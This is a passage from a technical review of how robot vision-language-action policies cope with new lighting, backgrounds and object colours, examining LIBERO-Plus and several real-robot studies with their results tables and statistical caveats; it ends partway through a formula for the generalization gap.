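LIBERO-Plus starts from LIBERO's 40 simulated tasks, which are divided into four suites. Spatial focuses on the arrangement of the objects, Object on the objects themselves and Goal on the task's goal, while the tasks in Long take several steps. Each variant keeps the task and changes one of seven things: the object layout, the third-person camera's position, the arm's starting posture, the instruction's wording, the lights, the background textures or the image quality. The models train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so they first encounter the changes in the test.

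To change lights and backgrounds, Fei and colleagues edit the scene file that the simulator reads. The light has four adjustable attributes:

- its diffuse colour, given as red, green and blue values, so that a lamp with only the red value above zero makes everything look reddish;
- its direction, which moves the shading across the objects;
- its specular strength, which makes highlights on shiny surfaces fainter or sharper;
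- its shadows, which are either on or off for the arm and the objects.

LIBERO-Plus varies the background in two ways. Changes to the scene theme replace the surroundings, for example a painted wall with a brick one, using a collection of 950 textures. Changes to the surface appearance alter the tabletop or floor where the robot works.

The final benchmark contains 10,030 variants, of which 1,142 change the lighting and 1,076 change the background. Even with one attempt per variant, chance shifts the lighting or background score by at most about 3 points either way, far less than in most real-robot tests.

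But each score combines the effects of several changes. The background score covers both new walls and new tabletops, although a patterned tabletop did far more harm than a patterned wall in Factor World's real-robot test. The lighting score covers all four attributes, and one variant can change several of them. The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* shows seven relit scenes, each labelled with the size of the changes. All seven have a new diffuse colour, and three also have a new light direction and stronger or weaker highlights. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) tests diffusion policies on 868 of the lighting variants and describes the benchmark as editing one attribute at a time, which doesn't match those three scenes.

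Fei and colleagues report scores by suite but not by light attribute, so the results can't be used to tell whether the light's direction matters more than its colour. The researchers do illustrate one failure in which a moved lamp casts new shadows and the model misjudges the target's position.

The benchmark has no exposure test either. Its image-quality category consists of fog, the distortion of textured glass and three kinds of blur. The benchmark also leaves the colour of the handled objects unchanged.

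### Results for the ten models

Three of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on OpenVLA but computes a whole series of movement values at once instead of predicting one token after another. The standard version is trained separately for each suite, the second has no wrist camera, and the third is trained on all four suites together. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional training by trial and error.

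The other models differ more. π0 generates movements by flow matching, and π0-FAST is the token-based version. NORA is a smaller token-based VLA. WorldVLA learns to predict the next camera image as well as actions, and UniVLA predicts abstract movement codes that a small decoder converts into actions for the particular robot.

| Model | No change | New light, first analysis | New background, first analysis | New light, final benchmark | New background, final benchmark |
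|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, suites trained together | 97.6% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 31.0% | 50.5% | 45.7% | 58.6% |
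| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 14.5% | 43.7% | 17.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

In the first analysis, OpenVLA had hardly any successes under new lighting, while the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all suites together fell by only 6 points. New backgrounds affected WorldVLA most, lowering its success rate by 65 points. Lighting reduced success more than background did for six of the ten models and less for the other four, so neither was consistently more harmful, even with the same tasks and the same changes.

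Fei and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively resilient to new lighting and backgrounds, which they regard as superficial visual changes. The averages support this better for backgrounds than for lighting. New backgrounds caused the smallest average loss of the seven changes, at 23 points, followed by new instructions at 25, new lighting and new object layouts at about 30 each, and image noise at 40. A moved camera and a new starting posture caused far larger losses, at about 60 points each. Lighting looks mild mainly because half of the models lost less than 15 points to it, while the other half lost between 27 and 72.

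The results by suite in the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* cast further doubt on any single ranking of the two changes. In the final benchmark, π0-FAST scores 73.2% under each change. On the Spatial suite, it succeeded in 37.0% of attempts under new lighting and 97.7% with new backgrounds. On the Long suite the order was reversed, with 91.6% under new lighting and 44.6% with new backgrounds. Each of these suite rates is based on more than 250 attempts, so chance explains little of the gap. The published results don't explain the reversal, but testing this model on only one suite can give a clear ranking that another suite contradicts.

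Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT for each combination. The model succeeded in 82.1% of attempts with new lighting alone, 85.75% with a new background alone and 67.1% with both. The rate with both changes is somewhat lower than either of two simple rules predicts. If only the harder change mattered, as Factor World's simulated pairs suggested, the rate would have stayed near 82%. If each change had removed the same fraction of successes as it did alone, the rate would have been about 72%.

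The supplement gives a p-value of 0.12 for an interaction between lighting and background, which would make the extra loss compatible with chance. But that test ignores the failures, which makes it much too likely to miss a real effect when most attempts succeed. With the failures included, a 5-point shortfall over 2,000 attempts would rarely arise by chance.

### Filtering and difficulty levels

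Fei and colleagues selected the final benchmark from 2,000 generated candidates for each of the seven kinds of change. They removed candidates that all or most of the tested models solved, so that scores would not bunch near 100%, and balanced the rest across attributes. This removed 858 lighting candidates and 924 background candidates, about twice as many as in any of the other five categories.

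All ten models scored higher under new lighting and new backgrounds in the final benchmark than in the first analysis. Removing easy cases should have lowered the scores, as it did for all ten models under changed camera positions. OpenVLA's 8.1% of 1,142 lighting variants is 93 successes, while its earlier 4.4% would be 88 successes out of the full 2,000 candidates. A subset cannot contain more successes than the whole set, so the first analysis must have used either different scenes or separate attempts. The balancing step may also have removed some of the harsher lights. The first analysis and the final benchmark are different tests, so one model's score from the first should not be compared with another model's score from the second.

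The difficulty levels have a related weakness. Fei and colleagues sorted the variants into five levels by how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each one. Level 1 holds the variants that all four solved and level 5 those that none did, so these four models necessarily score 100% on level 1 and 0% on level 5. RIPT-VLA and the other two versions of OpenVLA-OFT are closely related to one of the four, which leaves only OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA as fairly independent checks on the levels.

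The levels also don't measure how far the light or texture departs from the training scenes. A faint shadow that lowers these four models' success counts as harder than a strong tint that has little effect on them. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise the levels as potentially biased and hard to interpret.

### Does the wrist camera protect against new light?

Several models lost only about 10 points under new lighting, which surprised Fei and colleagues. To find out why, they replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when both cameras were black, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the third-person camera was black. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera supplies close-range information about shape and contact that stays stable when the light changes, while new lighting mainly affects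 the third-person view.

Their comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with and without the wrist camera gives this some support. In the first analysis, the model lost 11.3 points under new lighting with the camera and 27.1 without it. Under new backgrounds, it lost only 4.7 points with the camera and 2.8 without it. The wrist camera therefore seems to help with lighting in particular. Possibly the third-person image is good enough by itself when a new wall or tabletop leaves the objects looking the same, but not when new lighting changes how they look.

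The black-frame test shows that a model can do part of the work from an unaltered wrist image, but not that the wrist image stays the same when the lighting changes. The edits apply to the lamps in the scene, so the simulator renders both camera views under the new light. A red lamp also reddens a bowl in the wrist image, and with shadows switched on, the gripper can darken the object it is about to grasp.

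The benchmark's camera-position test separates the two views more cleanly because it moves only the third-person camera, leaving the wrist view unaffected at the start. Removing the wrist camera raised the performance loss in that test from 37.4 to 78.5 points. An equivalent lighting test would relight one of the two images and leave the other unchanged, which Fei and colleagues did not try.

The wrist view could also help even if it isn't stable, because an object fills more of a close-up image, so misjudging its edge by a few pixels moves the gripper less far off target. The third-person image evidently remained somewhat useful too, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of attempts under new lighting, well above what any of the three models achieved with that image blacked out.

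The benefit also varies a great deal between suites. These are the lighting scores in the final benchmark:

| Version of OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with wrist camera | 98.3% | 73.7% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| No wrist camera | 88.4% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 46.0% | 76.8% |
| With wrist camera, suites trained together | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 92.7% |

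Most of the difference between the first two versions comes from the Long suite, where success was 43 points lower without the wrist camera. On the Object suite, success was 12 points higher without it. Training on all suites together raised the Object score by 26 points without changing the cameras. Fei and colleagues trained the version without the wrist camera themselves and downloaded the other two, so the versions may differ in more than their cameras. With only one trained model per version, the gap could easily reflect the training run as well as the camera.

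As further evidence, Fei and colleagues cite OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have only the third-person view and, they write, often lost more than 60 points under new lighting. Their table shows losses of 72, 57 and 50 points, so only OpenVLA lost more than 60. OpenVLA also lost 45 points more than the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, which has the same single view and builds on the same pretrained network. Adding the wrist camera to OpenVLA-OFT reduced the loss by 16 points. How a model outputs movements and how its developers fine-tuned it may therefore matter more than the second camera.

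### Training on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues then tested whether training on changed scenes would help. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in scenes with new lights, textures, camera positions, instructions, image noise and extra objects, and kept the attempts that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations. None of the textures appeared in the test, and the lighting settings also differed. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on this data for another 100,000 steps and compared it with the version trained on all four suites together.

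Success rose from 92.7% to 94.9% under new lighting and from 91.0% to 93.9% with new backgrounds. The camera-position score rose far more, from 55.6% to 92.8%. The lighting score could have risen by at most 7.3 points, but the retrained model still failed about 30% less often under new lighting.

The evidence for that improvement is fairly weak. The 95% interval for the lighting gain runs from almost nothing to about 4 points, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The lighting score rose by 9 points on the Goal suite and hardly changed on the other three. The comparison model also received no extra training on ordinary scenes, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

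*LIBERO-X*, a separate benchmark with new scenes, includes a test of the LIBERO-Plus data outside the original tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on that data and measured 0.9% success on their easiest level. The same model reached 29.0% when fine-tuned on their own 2,520 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a simulated arm in virtual reality. They attribute the low score to reused movements, because LIBERO-Plus changes how the scenes look but the arm still follows the paths in the original recordings. Training on one benchmark's tasks and testing on another's would lower the score on its own, so the comparison shows the limits of the data set but doesn't prove their explanation.

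### Scores of newer models

By late 2026, the benchmark's lighting changes hardly affected strong models any more. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with 13 others, all trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations without the changed scenes. The last column of the table comes from LIBERO-Pro, another extension of LIBERO, which changes the appearance, colour and size of objects.

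| Model | Standard LIBERO | New light | New background | Changed object (LIBERO-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6% | 96.2% | 91.6% | – |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 99.1% | 96.6% | 97.7% | – |
| ImageWAM | 98.4% | 98.1% | 85.5% | – |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | – | 96.4% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
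| 4D-WAM | 98.6% | 94.3% | 57.7% | 79.9% |
| Flex-π | 98.5% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| VLAct | – | 96.7% | 96.7% | – |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3% | 97.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | – | 95.8% | 99.4% | – |
| UniWAM | 99.2% | 97.9% | 97.6% | – |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 87.7% |

All 14 lighting scores are between 94.3% and 99.6%. π0.5 scored 11 points higher than π0 under new lighting and 13 points higher with new backgrounds. CogACT2 failed on only about five of the 1,142 lighting variants, so the lighting test can now barely distinguish the best models.

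The models still differ in how well they handle new backgrounds. 4D-WAM lost only 4 points under new lighting but 41 with new backgrounds. 4D-WAM, Cosmos Policy and ImageWAM had no embodied pretraining, meaning earlier training on robot data or similar recordings of physical actions, and they scored between 57.7% and 88.9% with new backgrounds. Of the other 11 models, only OpenWAM-α scored below 90%. Training on many robot scenes may therefore help a model handle new backgrounds more than new lighting, but the models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

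Reports from October and November 2026 show a similar pattern at lower overall scores. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 96.9% under new lighting, compared with 72.6% across all variants. The model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reached 93.1% under new lighting and 93.6% with new backgrounds, but only 41.5% with a moved camera and 55.2% with image noise such as blur or fog.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of ABot-M0 with a different vision-language model succeeded in 1,084 of 1,142 lighting variants (94.9%) and 1,012 of 1,076 background variants (94.1%). Chance could easily explain the difference. *RoboSeed* also warns that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. A higher lighting score may mean that Fei and colleagues chose milder changes to lighting than to background textures.

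The lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus seem fairly mild. π0.5 scored 96.2% on them, yet it failed almost every time in the darkest scenes of Liu and colleagues' dimming test on LIBERO. The two experiments did not use identical training and image processing, but the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume a model with a high LIBERO-Plus score tolerates lighting changes in general.

CogACT2's training may be one reason for its high scores. Besides robot demonstrations, Liang and colleagues used about 24 million still images. They drew a virtual robot into these images and computed the movement it should make. They also randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, and added noise. They did not train a version without these colour changes to measure their effect on the lighting score.

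High scores on single changes also don't guarantee success when several occur together. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, randomised scenes combine new lighting and textures with extra objects, a different table height and reworded instructions. When trained only on clean scenes, CogACT2 fell from 90.4% in clean scenes to 74.0% in randomised ones, and π0.5 fell from 73.1% to 47.9%. When Liang and colleagues added 500 randomised demonstrations per task to the 50 clean ones, CogACT2 reached 94.8% in the randomised scenes.

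Fei and colleagues checked their findings with a small real-robot test of picking up cookies. The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* gives a success rate of 66.7% in the original scene and an average of 26.7% over three levels of background change (60%, 20% and 0%). New backgrounds and camera moves tied for the largest loss among the six changes tried on the robot, whereas in simulation new backgrounds had caused the smallest. All the rates for single levels are multiples of 20%, which suggests five attempts at each level. If each condition had 15 attempts, the 95% interval for the background loss would run from about 7 to 73 percentage points. The robot test did not include lighting changes.

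### When the object itself changes

In the table above, all eight models with LIBERO-Pro scores for both changed objects and new lighting did worse with changed objects, by 7 to 15 points. All but 4D-WAM also did worse with changed objects than with new backgrounds. The lighting result agrees with THE COLOSSEUM, where a new object colour hurt both of the stronger policies more than new lighting did. But LIBERO-Pro also changes the objects' size, which can require a different grasp, so the share of the loss due to colour is unknown.

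*LIBERO-X* varies object colour and texture in the fourth of its five cumulative levels. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly, level 2 shifts them further, and level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 adds new colours, textures and sizes, object types absent from training, and lookalikes that the robot must not pick up. Level 5 rewords the instruction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five VLAs on their own demonstrations, which already contained objects of many colours, textures and sizes, and ran each task ten times.

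| Model | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4, unseen objects | Level 4, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.8% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| π0 | 11.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| X-VLA | 10.3% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| π0.5 | 36.0% | 24.1% | 7.2% | 28.9% |

The average success rate fell by 12.7 points with the rearranged scenes of level 3 and by a further 5.5 points with the new objects of level 4. The 5.5-point drop understates the effect of the new objects because the success rate was already low. Relative to the preceding level, the success rate fell by about 43% at level 3 and about a third at level 4.

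Much of the loss at level 4 seems to come from unfamiliar objects. π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of attempts with unseen objects, compared with 28.9% with lookalikes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 8.6% of attempts with lookalikes, almost the same as its 8.8% at level 3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models handle distracting objects better than they connect an instruction to something new.

Colour also has a different role in *LIBERO-X* than in a lighting test. In one of the benchmark's examples, an orange book becomes a speckled navy one and the instruction changes with it, so the robot has to use the new colour to find the right book. If it fails, the model could have failed to recognise the object or misunderstood the instruction, or the unfamiliar appearance could have disturbed its grasp. The benchmark has no condition that changes only an object's colour and keeps the instruction the same.

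## Tablecloths, backdrops and coloured lamps in real-robot tests

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 ran larger real-robot tests than the small check in LIBERO-Plus. Each paper proposes a new method, runs the test as a side experiment, and includes older policies mostly for comparison.

### New tables and new walls

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, trained four VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5) to pick up a grocery item and drop it in a bin. The arm had an over-the-shoulder camera and a wrist camera. All 2,000 demonstrations, 250 for each of eight products, showed a single item beside the bin on an otherwise empty table. In that setting, all four models succeeded in at least 80% of attempts.

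The background test kept a single item on the table and had four steps: a new tablecloth, a new backdrop, pieces of coloured paper scattered on the table, and the new cloth and backdrop together. The tablecloth hurt the unmodified policies, including plain π0, the most, and adding the backdrop made little difference. *Clutter-Resistant Vision–Language–Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025, project page) reports their losses as 10 to 30 points. Each policy made 50 attempts per step, so chance could easily produce a 10-point loss but not a 30-point one.

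Factor World's real-robot test gave the same order. Here the cloth surrounds the item and probably fills much of the wrist camera's image.

The test is weak evidence of whether a new cloth makes a policy confuse one product with another, because only one item is on the table and a policy that ignores the instruction can still score 100%. When Vo and colleagues named a product other than the one on the table, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 usually picked up the one that was there, often in more than 75% of attempts. The losses therefore come from locating and grasping the item. Clutter was a much bigger problem than any cloth, with the unmodified policies falling below 10% as the number of other products on the table rose to seven.

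Vo and colleagues' method, OBEYED-VLA, removes the background before the image reaches the policy. A segmentation network outlines the objects, a vision-language model selects the ones relevant to the instruction, and the system blanks out everything else. It then replaces the remaining colours with estimated depth. New cloths and backdrops hardly affected the method.

That result follows almost directly from the design, since correct outlines keep the cloth out of the policy's input. It is still useful evidence that the plain policies failed because of irrelevant pixels. Vo and colleagues also tried masking without the depth step, but they report those results only for distractors and spatial instructions, so it is unknown how much of the protection comes from depth. The extra processing is slow. One pass with π0 takes 0.88 seconds, and π0 itself accounts for 0.15 seconds of that.

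Changing the table surface did not measurably reduce success in a smaller test by Ni, He and colleagues (2025), in *VO-DP*. VO-DP is a single-camera diffusion policy that processes images with VGGT, a model pretrained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The robot learned from 200 demonstrations to put a 3 cm cube on a plate. It succeeded in 85% of attempts on the bare desk. On white, pink and blue paper, the rates were 80%, 90% and 95%, not necessarily in that order. These rates are consistent with 20 attempts per surface, which would be too few to distinguish any of the paper results from 85%.

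Plain paper may have done less harm than Vo and colleagues' cloth because it has no pattern that could look like an object. VO-DP's image network, VGGT, may also have helped the policy tolerate coloured paper, but Ni and colleagues did not test their two comparison policies in the changed scenes, so it is unclear whether the network made a difference. In the ordinary scene, the standard diffusion policy succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts at this task, and DP3, which works from three-dimensional point clouds, succeeded in 44.

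### Coloured lamps

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, used a programmable LED lamp to light a two-armed robot's workspace in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. Each policy had learned five tasks from 50 demonstrations each, and it attempted each task five times under each colour. The success rates under normal light come from 20 attempts.

| Task | ThinkingVLA, normal light | ThinkingVLA, coloured light | π0.5, coloured light | π0, coloured light | UP-VLA, coloured light |
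|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Cup | 90% | 68% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Place Cubes | 85% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Arrange Blocks | 90% | 48% | 32% | 16% | 12% |
| Make Breakfast | 70% | 52% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| Assemble Equation | 90% | 68% | 56% | 40% | 0% |

Under the coloured lamps, ThinkingVLA's success rate over all five tasks fell from 85% to 63%. The 95% interval for that loss is about 11 to 33 points, so coloured light clearly hurt performance. Lu and colleagues report only the total, so the loss under each colour is unknown. Warm white is much closer to ordinary room light than the other four colours, so ThinkingVLA could have had a near-normal success rate under it and a much larger loss under blue or red.

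Lu and colleagues single out Arrange Blocks and Assemble Equation as particularly affected. In the first, the robot picks lettered blocks to complete the word "CORL", and in the second it works out a sum and places the right digits. They argue that both tasks depend on recognising particular blocks, whose appearance changes a great deal under coloured light. This makes sense optically, because a red letter on a white block fades under a red lamp, just as a red cube on a white table does.

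The results support this for Arrange Blocks, which lost 42 points. Place Cubes is a good comparison because the robot also has to choose the right objects, but by shape, and that task lost only 5 points. The difference between the two losses is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Assemble Equation fits less well. ThinkingVLA lost 22 points on it, the same as on Hang Cup, where the robot has no blocks to tell apart. The same is true of π0.5. In normal light it scored 60% on Make Breakfast and 80% on Assemble Equation, 10 points below ThinkingVLA on both long tasks. Coloured light lowered its score by 32 points on Make Breakfast and 24 on Assemble Equation.

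ThinkingVLA lost 22 points on Hang Cup and 18 on Make Breakfast, even though the demonstrations for these tasks included cups and plates of several colours. A coloured lamp also changes how the table and grippers look, which a differently coloured cup does not. Training with varied objects may therefore be a poor substitute for training under varied light.

#### Do predicted images help?

ThinkingVLA builds on π0.5. Before the robot moves, the model generates a short text about the next step, a picture of the expected scene and a second text about how to get there, in that order, and then computes the movement. Lu and colleagues partly attribute the model's lead under coloured light to the generated picture. They trained the image generator with data augmentation, and argue that this makes the picture change less with the lamp than the camera image does, giving the later steps a steadier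 basis.

UP-VLA fits this explanation poorly, since it also predicts images and did worst overall. Lu and colleagues suggest that ThinkingVLA's written reasoning may stabilise its predictions. But UP-VLA was already weak in normal light, at 30% on Make Breakfast and 20% on Assemble Equation, so its zeros under coloured light are weak evidence about the effect of predicting images.

The comparison with π0.5 gives mixed support. On Make Breakfast, ThinkingVLA's lead grew from 10 points in normal light to 24 in coloured light. On Assemble Equation, it barely changed, from 10 points to 12, even though Lu and colleagues consider this one of the two tasks most sensitive to colour.

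The proposed mechanism is also only a plausible guess, because the part of ThinkingVLA that computes movements still has access to the tinted camera image, and the generator starts from the same image. If the augmentation varied colours, it could have made the whole model more tolerant without any help from the generated picture. Lu and colleagues had already trained a version that writes down the next step but generates no picture. Running it under the coloured lamp would have tested the mechanism directly, but they report results for it only in normal light, where it averaged 69%.

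#### A flashlight instead of saturated colours

Ni and colleagues found that changes in lighting had almost no effect on VO-DP. The robot succeeded in 85% of attempts both in normal light and when the light blinked slowly, and in 80% when they set a flashlight to a random brightness and colour temperature for each cube position.

These changes were probably much milder than Lu and colleagues' lamp. Colour temperature runs from warm to cool white, so all three colour channels still receive a signal and an orange cube stays roughly orange. This version of VO-DP acts on one image at a time, so blinking reaches it as a series of brighter and darker images, each of which may be close to something it can handle.

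The cameras may also have offset some of the lighting change. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues report exposure or white-balance settings. Automatic white balance can cancel much of the difference between warm and cool white light, but it can't restore a colour channel that a pure red lamp leaves dark. Jin, Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour cloning under coloured LEDs.

### A cube of another colour

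VO-DP was much less robust to changes in the cube's colour. The demonstrations used only orange cubes. Success was about the same with a yellow cube (90%) as with an orange one (85%), but it dropped to 50% with one of the blue and green cubes and 40% with the other. If each colour had 20 attempts, as the rates suggest, blue and green together had 18 successes in 40, against 35 in 40 for orange and yellow. A gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance.

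Ni and colleagues report an average of 66.3% for this test, but that figure includes the orange cube, which makes the loss look smaller. The three new colours alone average 60%. The 85% reference is also uncertain, because the same policy succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts (97%) at the same task in the main experiment. Measured from that rate, the loss with blue and green would be more than 50 points.

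Ni and colleagues say that the policy's understanding of colour remains partly tied to its training data. If the cubes are always orange or the table is always white in the demonstrations, behaviour cloning doesn't penalise a policy for relying on that colour, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. Performance dropped even more with new object colours in THE COLOSSEUM's real-robot test, which used only five demonstrations per task, compared with 200 for VO-DP.

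Changing the cube's size is a useful comparison because it can require a different grasp. The success rate was 60% with a 2.5 cm cube and 50% with a 5 cm cube. Repainting the cube therefore lowered the success rate about as much as making it two-thirds wider, even though repainting didn't change the correct movement. Ni and colleagues report only success rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether the arm missed the blue and green cubes or never reached for them.

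DP3 would have been an informative comparison. Ni and colleagues used a version with colour input for stacking cubes, which suggests that the version for the single-cube task received only shape. Such a policy should hardly react to a change of colour, unless the new colour disturbs the depth sensor.

### Object, background and light on the same tasks

In *PF-RL*, Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) made all three kinds of change to the same four tasks, with 20 attempts per condition. A two-armed robot with one overhead and two wrist cameras folded clothes, stacked plates, put blocks in a bucket and arranged flowers in a vase. For the object test, the experimenters swapped the items for others of the same kind, which can change shape as well as colour.

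PF-RL is a training method, not a new way of processing images. It starts from π0.5, estimates how much closer each recorded movement brought the robot to its goal, and gives the more helpful movements more weight. The policy then practises on the real robot, with a person taking over when it gets stuck. Evo-RL is another method for improving a policy through real-robot practice. None of the changed objects, backgrounds or lights appeared in training. These are the results for folding clothes and stacking plates:

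| Task and policy | Original | New objects | New background | New light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold Clothes, π0.5 | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Fold Clothes, Evo-RL | 90% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Fold Clothes, PF-RL | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Stack all Plates, π0.5 | 70% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Stack all Plates, Evo-RL | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Stack all Plates, PF-RL | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

When folding clothes, all three policies were hurt most by the new lighting. With the plates, the new background hurt π0.5 and Evo-RL most, while lighting and background tied as the most harmful changes for PF-RL. Almost every individual loss in the table could be due to chance. The evidence that lighting affects folding is stronger when the three policies are pooled, with successes falling from 52 to 41 out of 60. Lighting may matter more for folding because a folded shirt has few fixed landmarks and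 its creases show up mainly through shading. Qing and colleagues describe the lighting change only as substantial and don't separate its colour from its direction.

Over both tasks and all three policies, the average loss was 7.5 points with new objects, 8.3 with a new background and 11.7 with new light. These figures are too close to rank the three changes.

PF-RL lost an average of 5 points under the changes, compared with 10 for π0.5 and 12.5 for Evo-RL. Its training doesn't target appearance, so any gain in tolerance would be a side effect, perhaps because a more reliable policy can make larger errors before it fails. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance, and Qing and colleagues trained each real-robot policy only once.

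### How much weight these tests can bear

Each team chose the cloths, lamps and objects, and trained or set up the policies it compared with its own method. A team naturally spends more effort on making its own method work, so the comparisons between methods deserve the most suspicion. The drop in a single policy's success rate after a change is more reliable, because the same trained policy produced both rates. It can still depend on how harsh a change the team chose.

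The other main weakness is that every study except Vo and colleagues' ran only about 20 attempts or fewer per changed condition.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, controls conditions more tightly by placing the robot inside a light box with calibrated cameras. To check reproducibility, a person new to the benchmark built a second copy at another location, where four policies made 90 attempts each. Their average success rates were within 3 points of those at the original site, in both familiar and changed conditions. None of the four appearance tests fixed the lighting and cameras in this way, so another laboratory repeating "new tablecloth" or "red light" could easily make a different change.

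Despite these weaknesses, all four studies found that at least one policy lost 20 points or more to a change that left the task the same, so the losses seen in simulators are not just a product of unrealistic images. Policies rarely failed completely, and most kept about half of their successes or more. The clearest exception, UP-VLA, had few successes even before the changes.

The four studies don't support a common ranking of how much object, background and light changes reduce performance. VO-DP's performance held up with new paper and a flashlight but not with a blue cube, while in Qing and colleagues' tests all three kinds of change lowered performance by about the same amount. In Fei and colleagues' simulations, the results for background and light varied just as much from model to model.

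Performance mostly fell furthest when the change affected what the robot used to find or recognise the object: the cloth around a grocery item, the letters on a block, or the colour of the only kind of cube it had ever picked up. Changes further from the object, such as a new backdrop, did less harm. There were exceptions: coloured paper directly under VO-DP's cube did no harm, and coloured light hurt performance even at hanging a cup. None of the four teams moved a lamp while keeping its colour and brightness the same, so the effect of lighting direction alone remains unknown from these tests.

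## RoLight: a side lamp, a dim room and coloured light on a policy trained under white light

When Jin, Wang and colleagues tested a policy trained under white light, it succeeded less often in a dim room and failed every trial under a side lamp or coloured light. They ran the experiment to evaluate RoLight, their method for relighting recorded demonstrations, but these results for the unmodified policy are at least as informative.

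### One policy under six new lights

The policy used ResNet-18, a standard image network, to condense the picture from a single fixed camera, and a small second network to turn the result into movements. It learned by behaviour cloning from 200 demonstrations per task, recorded under white light with few shadows. In one task, a seven-joint arm picked up a green plastic pear with a suction gripper and put it on a plate. In the other, it took a black square nut by its handle and fitted it onto a red peg.

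The researchers tested the policy under six lighting conditions, using a programmable LED panel. "Side" cast strong shadows, "Regional" put a blue highlight on part of the scene, and "Dim" was low light. In the other three, the panel shone pure red, green or blue at 4,600 lux. That is more than three times the 1,400 lux that Jin, Yang and colleagues treat as common room lighting in RoboLight.

The researchers tested three versions of the policy, which differed in how they had altered the training images. They ran 720 rollouts in total under the new lights, 20 for each combination of task, light and version, and scored whether the arm reached the area of the object and whether it then completed the task. The table gives these two rates for each version, in that order.

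| Light | Object | Random cropping only | Colour jitter added | Relit demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pear | 100% / 60% | – | – |
| Original | Nut | 100% / 85% | – | – |
| Dim | Pear | 100% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 100% / 40% |
| Dim | Nut | 95% / 55% | 95% / 45% | 100% / 80% |
| Side | Pear | 0% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 8% / 0% |
| Side | Nut | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% | 90% / 40% |
| Regional | Pear | 5% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 100% / 20% |
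| Regional | Nut | 0% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 45% |
| Red | Pear | 0% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 60% / 0% |
| Red | Nut | 0% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Green | Pear | 15% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Green | Nut | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 100% / 10% |
| Blue | Pear | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 85% / 5% |
| Blue | Nut | 5% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 95% / 0% |

These rates follow from a measure that Jin, Wang and colleagues call the generalization gap,

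$$\frac{S_0 - S}{S_0}$$

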